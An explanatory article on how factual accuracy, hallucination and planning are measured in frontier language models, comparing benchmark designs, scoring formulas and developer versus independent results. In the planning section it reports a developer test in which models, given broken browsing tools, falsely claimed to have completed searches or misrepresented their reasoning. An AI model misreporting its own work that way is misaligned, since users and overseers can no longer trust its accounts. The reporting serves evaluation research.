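# Factual accuracy, hallucination and planning in frontier language models: how they are measured and how developers' claims compare with independent tests

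## What do factual accuracy, hallucination and planning mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents, write software and organise work that takes many steps. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Developers usually announce that a new frontier model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor and handles longer and harder tasks.

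Factual accuracy is the extent to which a model's statements are true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the model's source. Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further to be an assistant that follows instructions, typically using people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage adds a step in which the model checks a statement against the world. The process that correctly completes a sentence about the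 capital of France will also complete one about an obscure person's birthday, and the second sentence will read just as well even if the date is wrong.

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

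Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why models get some kinds of fact wrong and not others. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can turn it into a sorter of true statements from false ones: accept a statement if its probability exceeds some threshold. The proof shows that a pre-trained model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the sorter's error rate. This holds when the model's probabilities roughly match the training text and false alternatives far outnumber true ones. Spelling follows patterns, so the sorter does well and misspellings are rare. Birthdays follow none. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never met the right date in training has no way to pick it out. For arbitrary facts of this sort, in a simplified setting, the result becomes

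hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number can be used to estimate how many facts the text missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The proof covers only pre-training, and fine-tuning can lower the error rate. The proof also doesn't explain some hallucinations. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though training text tends to mention these works many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model stores this information poorly.

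The wording of a wrong answer usually doesn't show that the model is guessing, at least in the five openly downloadable models that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested on 142 factual questions in *Wrong with Confidence*. About 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (25% of the time, against 11% when they were right), but more than a third of the hedged answers were correct. None of the five is a frontier model, and the team ran them with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the percentages may not apply to the best current systems.

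### Agreement with the world and agreement with a source

Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world. For example, a model passes a test of factuality if it correctly answers "2019" to the question "In what year did the US Food and Drug Administration approve the first Ebola vaccine?"

Suppose a user pastes in a news article about the approval and asks for a summary. The summary should be grounded, meaning that it agrees with the document the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that contradicts the article by claiming the agency rejected the vaccine. A summary can also be true but ungrounded. If it includes the vaccine's trade name and the article doesn't, the addition is correct but unsupported, and Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, count that as a hallucination too. A summary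 can also be grounded but false if it repeats a misprint in the article.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) supports the view that it should be kept entirely separate from factuality, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging hallucination requires only comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. The broader definition given above covers both kinds of failure. A particular test usually counts only one of them, so two "hallucination rates" for the same model may be largely unrelated.

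Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training, without documents or search. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can rely on recall to name the capital of Australia, but it needs to search to find out whether a nearby pharmacy is open this afternoon. Search fills gaps in recall, but as Sharpton and colleagues point out, a model that finds the right page can still misread it.

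A model that does well on one of these abilities may do poorly on another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored recall, search and grounding separately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recall (76% to 63%) but lower on grounding (69% to 74%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% on recall and 73% on search, but the two parts use different questions, so the gap does not show how much search alone helped. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found that models good at locating facts in documents may still invent facts that the documents do not contain. In one set of runs, Qwen3 235B, a large open model, answered about 89% of all questions correctly but made something up for more than a fifth of the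 questions whose answers were missing from the documents.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

A model can answer the Ebola question correctly ("2019"), answer it incorrectly ("2016"), or abstain by replying that it does not know. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a widely used set of short factual questions, uses the same three categories. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

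Some replies are hard to grade under this scheme. Sadi and colleagues removed the Apache leader Geronimo's name from a question about his tribe, leaving "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response is to ask which chief. The two human graders at first marked many such replies as incorrect, but the team later reclassified 247 replies, most of them requests for the missing information, as abstentions. Without this review, the same replies would have produced a higher error count.

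Abstentions also decide what a count of wrong answers means. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models, both now old, on SimpleQA without web search:

| Outcome | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini have nearly the same accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini gave about three times as many wrong answers, largely because GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted only 48% of the questions and declined the rest. GPT-5-thinking-mini got more than half of its attempts wrong, compared with about three quarters for o4-mini. The newer model is therefore more reliable, but by less than the difference in total wrong answers suggests.

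The share of questions that end in a wrong answer can fall even when the answers a model gives become less accurate. When Sadi and colleagues removed names from their questions, this share fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification a third of the time. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%.

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would never be wrong, and something close to this helps very small models. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori, which a model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while a model that knows a little must judge whether it knows enough to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented microbe names and told them that they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The share of invented names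 that a model classified as if they were real ranged from 0.5% to 92%. A model can be very good at rejecting invented names without knowing much about the world. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, had the best result, but by OpenAI's own figures it answers only 11% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

Fine-tuning does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

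### What makes a plan right or wrong

Each action in a plan has conditions that must hold when its turn comes, and each action changes the situation for the next, so one bad step can spoil everything after it. Suppose someone asks a model to organise a Saturday in which they get a haircut, collect a suit from a dry-cleaner that closes at noon, and reach a wedding across town by two. A reply that puts the haircut at 11:30 and the dry-cleaner at 12:15 fails because the shop will be shut, though it can look as competent as a good plan.

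A plan, like a factual claim, can be convincing but wrong, and both can be checked against something outside the text. A date can be checked against a reliable record, and the Saturday plan against opening hours and a clock. A short factual question normally has one right answer, but several orders of errands might work, so comparing a plan with a single reference solution is not enough. Someone has to carry out the steps or simulate them. A program can do this automatically for puzzles written in a formal notation, such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For messier work, evaluators often look at the end result. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of business tasks carried out with live software tools, the grade depends on the state of the company databases when the model has finished.

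Some tasks have no workable plan, and the model should then say so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company deliberately broke the web-browsing tools that a model needed. OpenAI classed 61% of the responses from its older o3 model as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned, compared with 11% for GPT-5-thinking. When a model falsely says that it has completed a search, its planning failure also becomes a factual error. Some tests now grade planning and factual accuracy together. In a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

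### Who runs the tests, and what changes the score

Much of the published evidence comes from developers, who report their own tests in a system card (or model card), a document they release with the model. Commercial evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run many companies' models through the same tests and publish rankings. Academic researchers tend to ask narrower questions, often about smaller or older models, and explain their methods in more detail. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test frontier models, but focus more on security risks and human oversight than on everyday facts.

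Benchmarks are not always independent of the developers whose models they test. Google researchers wrote the FACTS questions, and Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the evaluation, so FACTS is not an independent evaluation of Gemini. A Google model ranked first in the launch results. Google's involvement does not make the scores wrong, and Google keeps some of the questions private so that nobody can train on them.

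Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model, most obviously on whether it can search the web. Results with and without search are poor guides to each other. OpenAI notes that its ChatGPT app browses the web by default, while many requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach a model, do not use browsing, so it measured GPT-5's factual errors with browsing on and with it off.

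Another is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Its effect can be small. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly at its maximum setting and 77% two settings lower. More effort also doesn't always improve results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 first said that the model did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a long simulation of running a vending-machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort.

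An app is a product built around one or more models, so the model that answers can vary. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT automatically routed each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and switched to smaller versions once a user reached the usage limit. Developers using the API could call a particular model directly. A test of the app and a test of a single model through the API may therefore measure different things, even if both are reported as tests of GPT-5.

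Outside evaluators encountered a form of this problem with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's filters screened prompts for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts instead. The API returned a refusal for these prompts unless the evaluator had switched on a similar fallback. Vals AI scored the model both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 93% right and ranked second with the fallback, but got 56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference of about 37 points comes from questions that Fable 5 did not answer.

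## How is a hallucination rate calculated from short factual questions?

Short factual questions are the simplest way to test what a model knows, because each has one brief answer that a grader can check against a key. A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total, but developers and evaluators use different totals, so the same replies can yield a rate of 12% or 57%.

### SimpleQA

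OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 questions. A human trainer wrote each question and found its answer on the web, and then a second trainer answered it without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about who currently leads a country would not qualify. (Some errors got through anyway, and Google researchers later published a smaller, corrected version.)

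The trainers also looked for questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong. GPT-4o, then one of the company's best models, answered only about 38% correctly. That score is low mostly because of how the trainers picked the questions, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o's everyday answers were right.

OpenAI gives an example of how the grader applies SimpleQA's three grades. The question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names both Weghorst and his teammate Virgil van Dijk is graded "incorrect" because part of it contradicts the correct answer. A reply that names nobody and suggests looking up the match is graded "not attempted".

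To get a single number, OpenAI combined the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share of its attempts that were correct. The combination is an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower one. If C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions, then

F-score = 2 × (C/N) × (C/(C + W)) ÷ (C/N + C/(C + W)) = 2C / (N + C + W).

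A model can't get a high F-score by answering only the three questions it is surest of, because C/N would be tiny. But the F-score penalizes wrong answers fairly lightly. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, GPT-5-thinking-mini has an F-score of about 30% and o4-mini about 24%, a small gap given that o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The gap is small because replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" only lowers the denominator in the right-hand form of the formula by one and leaves the numerator unchanged. A model that knows 40 answers out of 100 scores 40% if it answers the other 60 wrongly, and only 57% if it declines them.

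### How AA-Omniscience works

A newer test, AA-Omniscience, covers more specialised knowledge and subtracts points for wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The topics fall into six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics.

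Jackson and colleagues, all from Artificial Analysis, used an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions. The agent drew facts from authoritative sources such as official documentation, turned them into questions, and filtered and revised the drafts. One draft read "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases would fit, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when Python 3.13's documentation was last changed, because that tests knowledge of one web page rather than of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard enough. The team acknowledges that questions written by GPT-5 could suit OpenAI's own models better than others.

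During the test, models have no documents and no search, so the scores concern parametric knowledge only. The instructions ask for just the answer and invite the model to admit that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then gives each reply one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

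| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct: accurate, but not at the level of detail the question asked for |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
| A statement that the model isn't certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

Whether a reply counts as a wrong answer or an abstention depends on its wording. In another of the team's examples, the question is who first proposed a particular thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it isn't aware of who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as "not attempted" because the admission of ignorance comes before the names. A reply of just "Alvin Goldman" would have been wrong.

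In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a revised version, v1.1, with 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as the first version. According to its methodology page, the company dropped saturated questions (those that strong models had stopped getting wrong), removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the first version because the questions changed, so one model's v1 score can't be compared with another's v1.1 score.

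### Three measures from four counts

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, P the number of partially correct ones and A the number of abstentions. AA-Omniscience has three measures:

accuracy = C / (C + W + P + A)

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + A)

net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + W + P + A)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero.

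The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If a model answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong, its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer to the only remaining question.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate are shares of different totals, so they can add up to more than 100%. In the first set of results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The accuracy is a share of all the questions, but the hallucination rate is a share of only the 61% that GPT-5 did not get right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions.

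The net score depends on a decision to make one wrong answer cancel one right answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) defended having a penalty by contrasting facts with programming, where an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work. In the company's view, a model should never make up a fact. That argument supports a penalty but doesn't settle its size, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could take off half a point instead of a whole one. They also point out the odd result that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in the first results because only three models scored above zero. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

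### A worked example from current results

Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers are wrong (79 − 67). The remaining 9% are partial answers or abstentions. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%.

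The 57% is approximate. Artificial Analysis rounds accuracy and the net score to whole points, and the unrounded figures could give a rate from about 51% to 63%. There is also sampling error. If the 3,000 questions were a random sample of all the questions the company might have asked, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points either way for Fable 5.2's accuracy and about four points for its hallucination rate, which is based on only about 630 questions. The rate becomes less precise as a model's accuracy improves, because there are fewer questions left to calculate it from.

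Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, at medium effort. At high effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 11%, an accuracy of 58% and a net score of 54. The hallucination rate nearly triples between the two settings, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without the setting. An older Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, also has a rate of 4%, but at high effort. Its accuracy is 48% and its net score is 46, so about 2% of its answers are wrong and about half are partial answers or abstentions.

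Claude Opus 5.5 makes a useful fourth case. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% at maximum effort, and those two numbers are enough to recover its accuracy. If a is accuracy and r the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of wrong answers is r(1 − a). The net score divided by 100 is then a − r(1 − a), and rearranging gives

a = (net score/100 + r) / (1 + r) = (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50 ≈ 0.65.

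Opus 5.5 therefore gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. The table compares the four models, using three ways to express their wrong answers as a percentage. Several figures come from the arithmetic above and are approximate.

| Model and effort | Correct | Partial or abstained | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of correct and wrong answers | Wrong, out of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
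| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 50% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Each of the last three columns could count as a "hallucination rate", and each has a use. Wrong answers as a share of all questions show a person who asks the model many things how many falsehoods to expect. Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers combined help a person with a definite answer decide whether to believe it. The last column, which Artificial Analysis publishes, describes what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer.

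The choice of denominator changes how far apart the models seem. Fable 5.2's rate of wrong answers is six times Argon's out of all questions, about three times out of definite answers, and about 14 times out of everything not correct. The choice can also change the models' order. Opus 5.5 has a higher rate of wrong answers than Fable 5.2 by the first two measures, but Fable 5.2 has the higher published hallucination rate, which is the third. This is because Fable 5.2 answers so many more questions correctly that its wrong answers make up a larger share of the few that remain. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since the lowest rate consistent with Fable 5.2's figures is still slightly above Opus 5.5's.

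Over 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives about 31 more right answers than Argon and about 10 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better source of facts if a wrong answer does less than roughly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm could well be greater than that for someone who can't easily check the answers and would act on them, and Argon would then be the safer choice. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which favours Fable 5.2.

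Artificial Analysis weights accuracy and hallucination differently in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking that combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the index, but the index doesn't use the net score. Instead, accuracy contributes up to 10 points and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, up to 5. By this arithmetic, Fable 5.2 and Carbon at high effort get about 10 points each, although Fable 5.2 is 13 points ahead on the net score calculated from the same replies.

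### Why a very small model can have a low rate

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the board, 8%. It has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to recall more facts, so a model this small is unlikely to know many of the answers. It can still have a low hallucination rate if it usually declines to answer.

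A model with a low hallucination rate can still get most of the answers it gives wrong. For example, a small model that answers 5 of 100 questions correctly and has an 8% hallucination rate gets 8% of the other 95 wrong, or between seven and eight questions. About 60% of its definite answers are therefore wrong. Its net score is slightly below zero, but it would still rank near the top of a list sorted from lowest to highest hallucination rate.

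Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it treats a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, had an accuracy of 16%, against 39% for GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was 26%, against 81% for GPT-5. Haiku had the higher net score, about −6 to GPT-5's −10. But GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers, and a user who could check each one might reasonably have preferred it.

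Jackson and colleagues see a use for models like Haiku, which can answer fairly few questions correctly but are good at identifying the ones they can't. Such a model can pass those questions to a search tool instead of guessing. In such a system, the hallucination rate may matter more than accuracy, because search can supply a missing fact only if the model passes the question on.

Comparing two models' rates directly is also a problem, because each rate covers a different set of questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers the 21% of questions that it failed to answer correctly, which are presumably among the hardest on the test. Argon's covers 52%, including many that Fable 5.2 got right. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models failed to answer correctly. Even then, the rate would not separate guesses from errors learned in training. A wrong date that a model learned from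 many web pages counts the same as one it made up, even though the model may have no sign that the learned date is wrong.

### Ordinary use

A hallucination rate of 57% does not mean that Fable 5.2 makes things up in 57% of its answers. It doesn't mean that on the test, where 12% of the answers are wrong, and still less in ordinary conversation. For any set of questions,

share of answers that are wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

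Both numbers on the right depend on the questions. Suppose that people's everyday factual questions are much easier than those on AA-Omniscience, and that a model gets 97% of them right. If it treated the remaining 3% as Fable 5.2 treats the questions it misses on the test, about 1.7% of its answers would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the 57% from one set of questions may not hold for another. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that their sorting of models into more and less reliable groups may not carry over to questions of different difficulty.

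The questions are selected to be harder than those in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis wants questions that only an expert could answer, and it removes those that have become too easy. Otherwise, the best models would all score near the top and be hard to tell apart. But this selection also makes the score a poor guide to how models handle the questions people usually ask, many of which are easy. AA-Omniscience also forbids web search, which many people have available when they use a model.

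Other differences tend to make the published rate understate the errors users meet. The test prompt invites the model to say when it doesn't know the answer, and most users don't include that instruction. Each question asks for a single fact, while a normal answer may contain dozens of claims that could be false. All the questions in the first version were in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the scores may be too flattering for someone who asks in Swahili about Kenyan law. It isn't known how far these effects offset the earlier ones, so the published rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the errors a user will meet.

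An average over 42 topics also doesn't show the large differences between fields. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 was best on business questions and Grok 4 was best in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a hospital or law firm choosing a model today still has reason to check the score for its own field before the overall score.

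## How are false claims counted in long answers and conversations?

A one-line answer is either right or wrong, but a biography or a page of legal advice may contain 30 statements, two of them false. A single mark for the whole answer would hide either the two errors or the 28 correct statements, so evaluators usually divide a long answer into separate claims and check each one.

### From an answer to a score

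Min and colleagues set out the best-known version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). A person or a language model first breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and then looks up whether a chosen reference source supports each one. Min and colleagues had language models write short biographies and used Wikipedia as the source.

Suppose a model writes the following about an invented botanist:

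> Marta Lindqvist, born in 1931, was a Swedish botanist. She studied in Uppsala and spent eleven years cataloguing mosses in Iceland. Her 1968 field guide won a national prize. She died in Stockholm in 2004.

A checker might divide this into ten claims and compare them with an encyclopedia article:

| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1931 | Agrees | Supported |
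| She was Swedish | Agrees | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
| She studied in Uppsala | Agrees | Supported |
| She catalogued mosses in Iceland | Agrees | Supported |
| She spent eleven years doing so | Gives seven years | Not supported |
| She published a field guide in 1968 | Agrees | Supported |
| The guide won a national prize | Mentions no prize | Not supported |
| She died in Stockholm | Agrees | Supported |
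| She died in 2004 | Agrees | Supported |

The source supports eight of the ten claims, so the biography scores 80%. A model's FActScore is the average of these percentages over all the biographies it writes.

The article contradicts the claim about the eleven years but doesn't mention the prize, which Lindqvist may really have won. A claim marked "not supported" may therefore be true, and a reference source with little detail makes a model look less accurate than it is.

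The score also depends on how the checker divides the text. "She published a field guide in 1968" could count as two claims, that she wrote a guide and that it came out in 1968, and the biography would then score 9 out of 11, or 82%. If the checker counted "Swedish botanist" as one claim, the score would be 7 out of 9, or 78%. A difference of a few points between two tests may come only from how they divide the text.

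*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. This holds for a date of death but not for "she was the finest botanist of her generation". The second is that the source doesn't contradict itself. The third is that every claim matters equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer would count no more than a wrong publication year.

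### Why short answers score well, and how F1@K corrects for it

If the model had written only "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist", it would have scored 100%. The share of a model's claims that the source supports is called precision, and a model can raise it by saying less. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a model can also gain by declining to answer, because the average covers only the requests it answers. A model that writes about 20 famous people with 95% precision and declines to write about 80 obscure ones would score 95%. A model that writes equally well about the famous people and with 60% precision about the obscure ones would score 67%, although it gives users everything the first model does and much more.

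The missing quantity is recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the facts about, say, a botanist. In 2024 a team mostly from Google DeepMind proposed a workaround. The team also introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for long answers on 38 topics, and SAFE, an automatic checker.

SAFE uses a language model to split the answer into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "her 1968 field guide" becomes "Marta Lindqvist's 1968 field guide". SAFE drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model sends several queries to Google Search and decides whether the results support it. The web covers far more than one encyclopedia, but web pages often contradict each other, so SAFE cannot assume that its source is consistent. It also relies on a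 language model at every step, and that model can make mistakes.

To score the answer, let S be the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims that a reader is likely to want. Then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1@K is a harmonic mean, so an answer needs both precision and recall to do well. The table applies F1@K to the one-sentence answer, the ten-claim biography and an imaginary 40-claim essay, with K set to 10 and then 64. The LongFact team used 64 because it was the median number of claims in the answers they collected.

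| Answer | Supported | Not supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 6% |
| Biography | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 22% |
| Essay | 24 | 16 | 60% | 75% | 46% |

The single sentence scores highest on precision, the biography on F1@10, and the essay on F1@64, despite its 16 unsupported claims. Choosing K means judging how much the reader wants to know, which no experiment can settle.

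F1@K also has a weakness opposite to that of precision. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

Each additional supported claim adds two to the numerator and one to the denominator, while each unsupported claim adds one to the denominator. As long as the answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The biography's F1@64 is 22%, so the model would raise its expected score by adding any claim with more than an 11% chance of being supported. F1@K with a large K therefore rewards a model for padding its answer with doubtful claims, although precision has the opposite problem of rewarding it for leaving out true ones.

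### Share of claims and share of answers

A reader of a long answer may care more about whether it contains any false claim than about what share of its claims are false. OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for its GPT-5 models, and the two can differ greatly.

If 100 answers contain 30 claims each and 2% of the claims are false, there are 60 false claims out of 3,000. If each false claim is in a different answer, 60% of the answers contain an error. If the false claims are in as few answers as possible, two answers contain only false claims and the other 98 contain none. In general, if p is the share of false claims and n is the number of claims per answer, the share of answers with at least one false claim is between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is smaller).

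If each claim has the same chance of being false regardless of the others,

share of answers with at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim. The true figure is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. A model with little information about a person will get several facts about them wrong.

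The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model cuts the share of false claims from 2% to 1.5% but writes answers twice as long. By the same formula, the share of answers with an error rises from 45% to 60%. Its developer could correctly report a quarter fewer errors per claim, even though users would get flawed answers more often. That may not bother a student who wants an overview of a topic, but it matters to a lawyer filing a brief with 30 citations, because every one of them has to be right.

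### How HalluHard checks cited claims

HalluHard, released in February 2026, checks conversations claim by claim. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, researchers at EPFL, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems created it because the best models were already close to the maximum score on older tests. With web search, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, and the researchers estimate that about 3% of that test is faulty.

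The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 200 on programming and 750 on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines. To limit costs, the team ran all the programming questions but only 100 from each of the other three fields. A separate language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions in each conversation. Each tested model therefore gave three replies in each of 500 conversations.

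Outside programming, the instructions require the model to cite a source wherever it relies on one. A language model then picks out the cited claims, and the team samples up to five from each reply. For each claim, a judge model searches the web, opens the full source (including PDF files) and checks that it exists exactly as cited and fully supports what the model wrote about it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In an example from The Decoder, a model cited a real source for a claim about SimpleQA but partly made up what the source contained.

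HalluHard counts a correct statement of law as a hallucination if the citation gives the wrong year for the case. It also counts a claim that the source supports only in part. But it gives the model the benefit of the doubt when the judge can't open a page, and its sample excludes false statements that have no citation. Its hallucination rate therefore mostly measures how far a reader can trust a model's citations, which is closer to grounding than to factuality.

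The researchers argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and those that write little. Sampling does stop long replies from dominating the total, but a reply with five safe claims will still tend to score higher than one with the same five and twenty riskier ones, so the test keeps the basic weakness of precision.

For programming, the judge, here OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with web search, reads the whole reply instead of checking each claim separately. This is because a model's code may define a function in one place and use it in another, and a judge that looked up the function on the web would wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist. If the judge finds an invented installation step, software import or function call, the entire reply counts as a hallucination. The published average therefore mixes shares of replies, for programming,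 with shares of claims, for everything else.

### Results with and without web search

HalluHard's first results cover models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the strongest of these 2025 models, rounded to the nearest whole percent.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
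| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |

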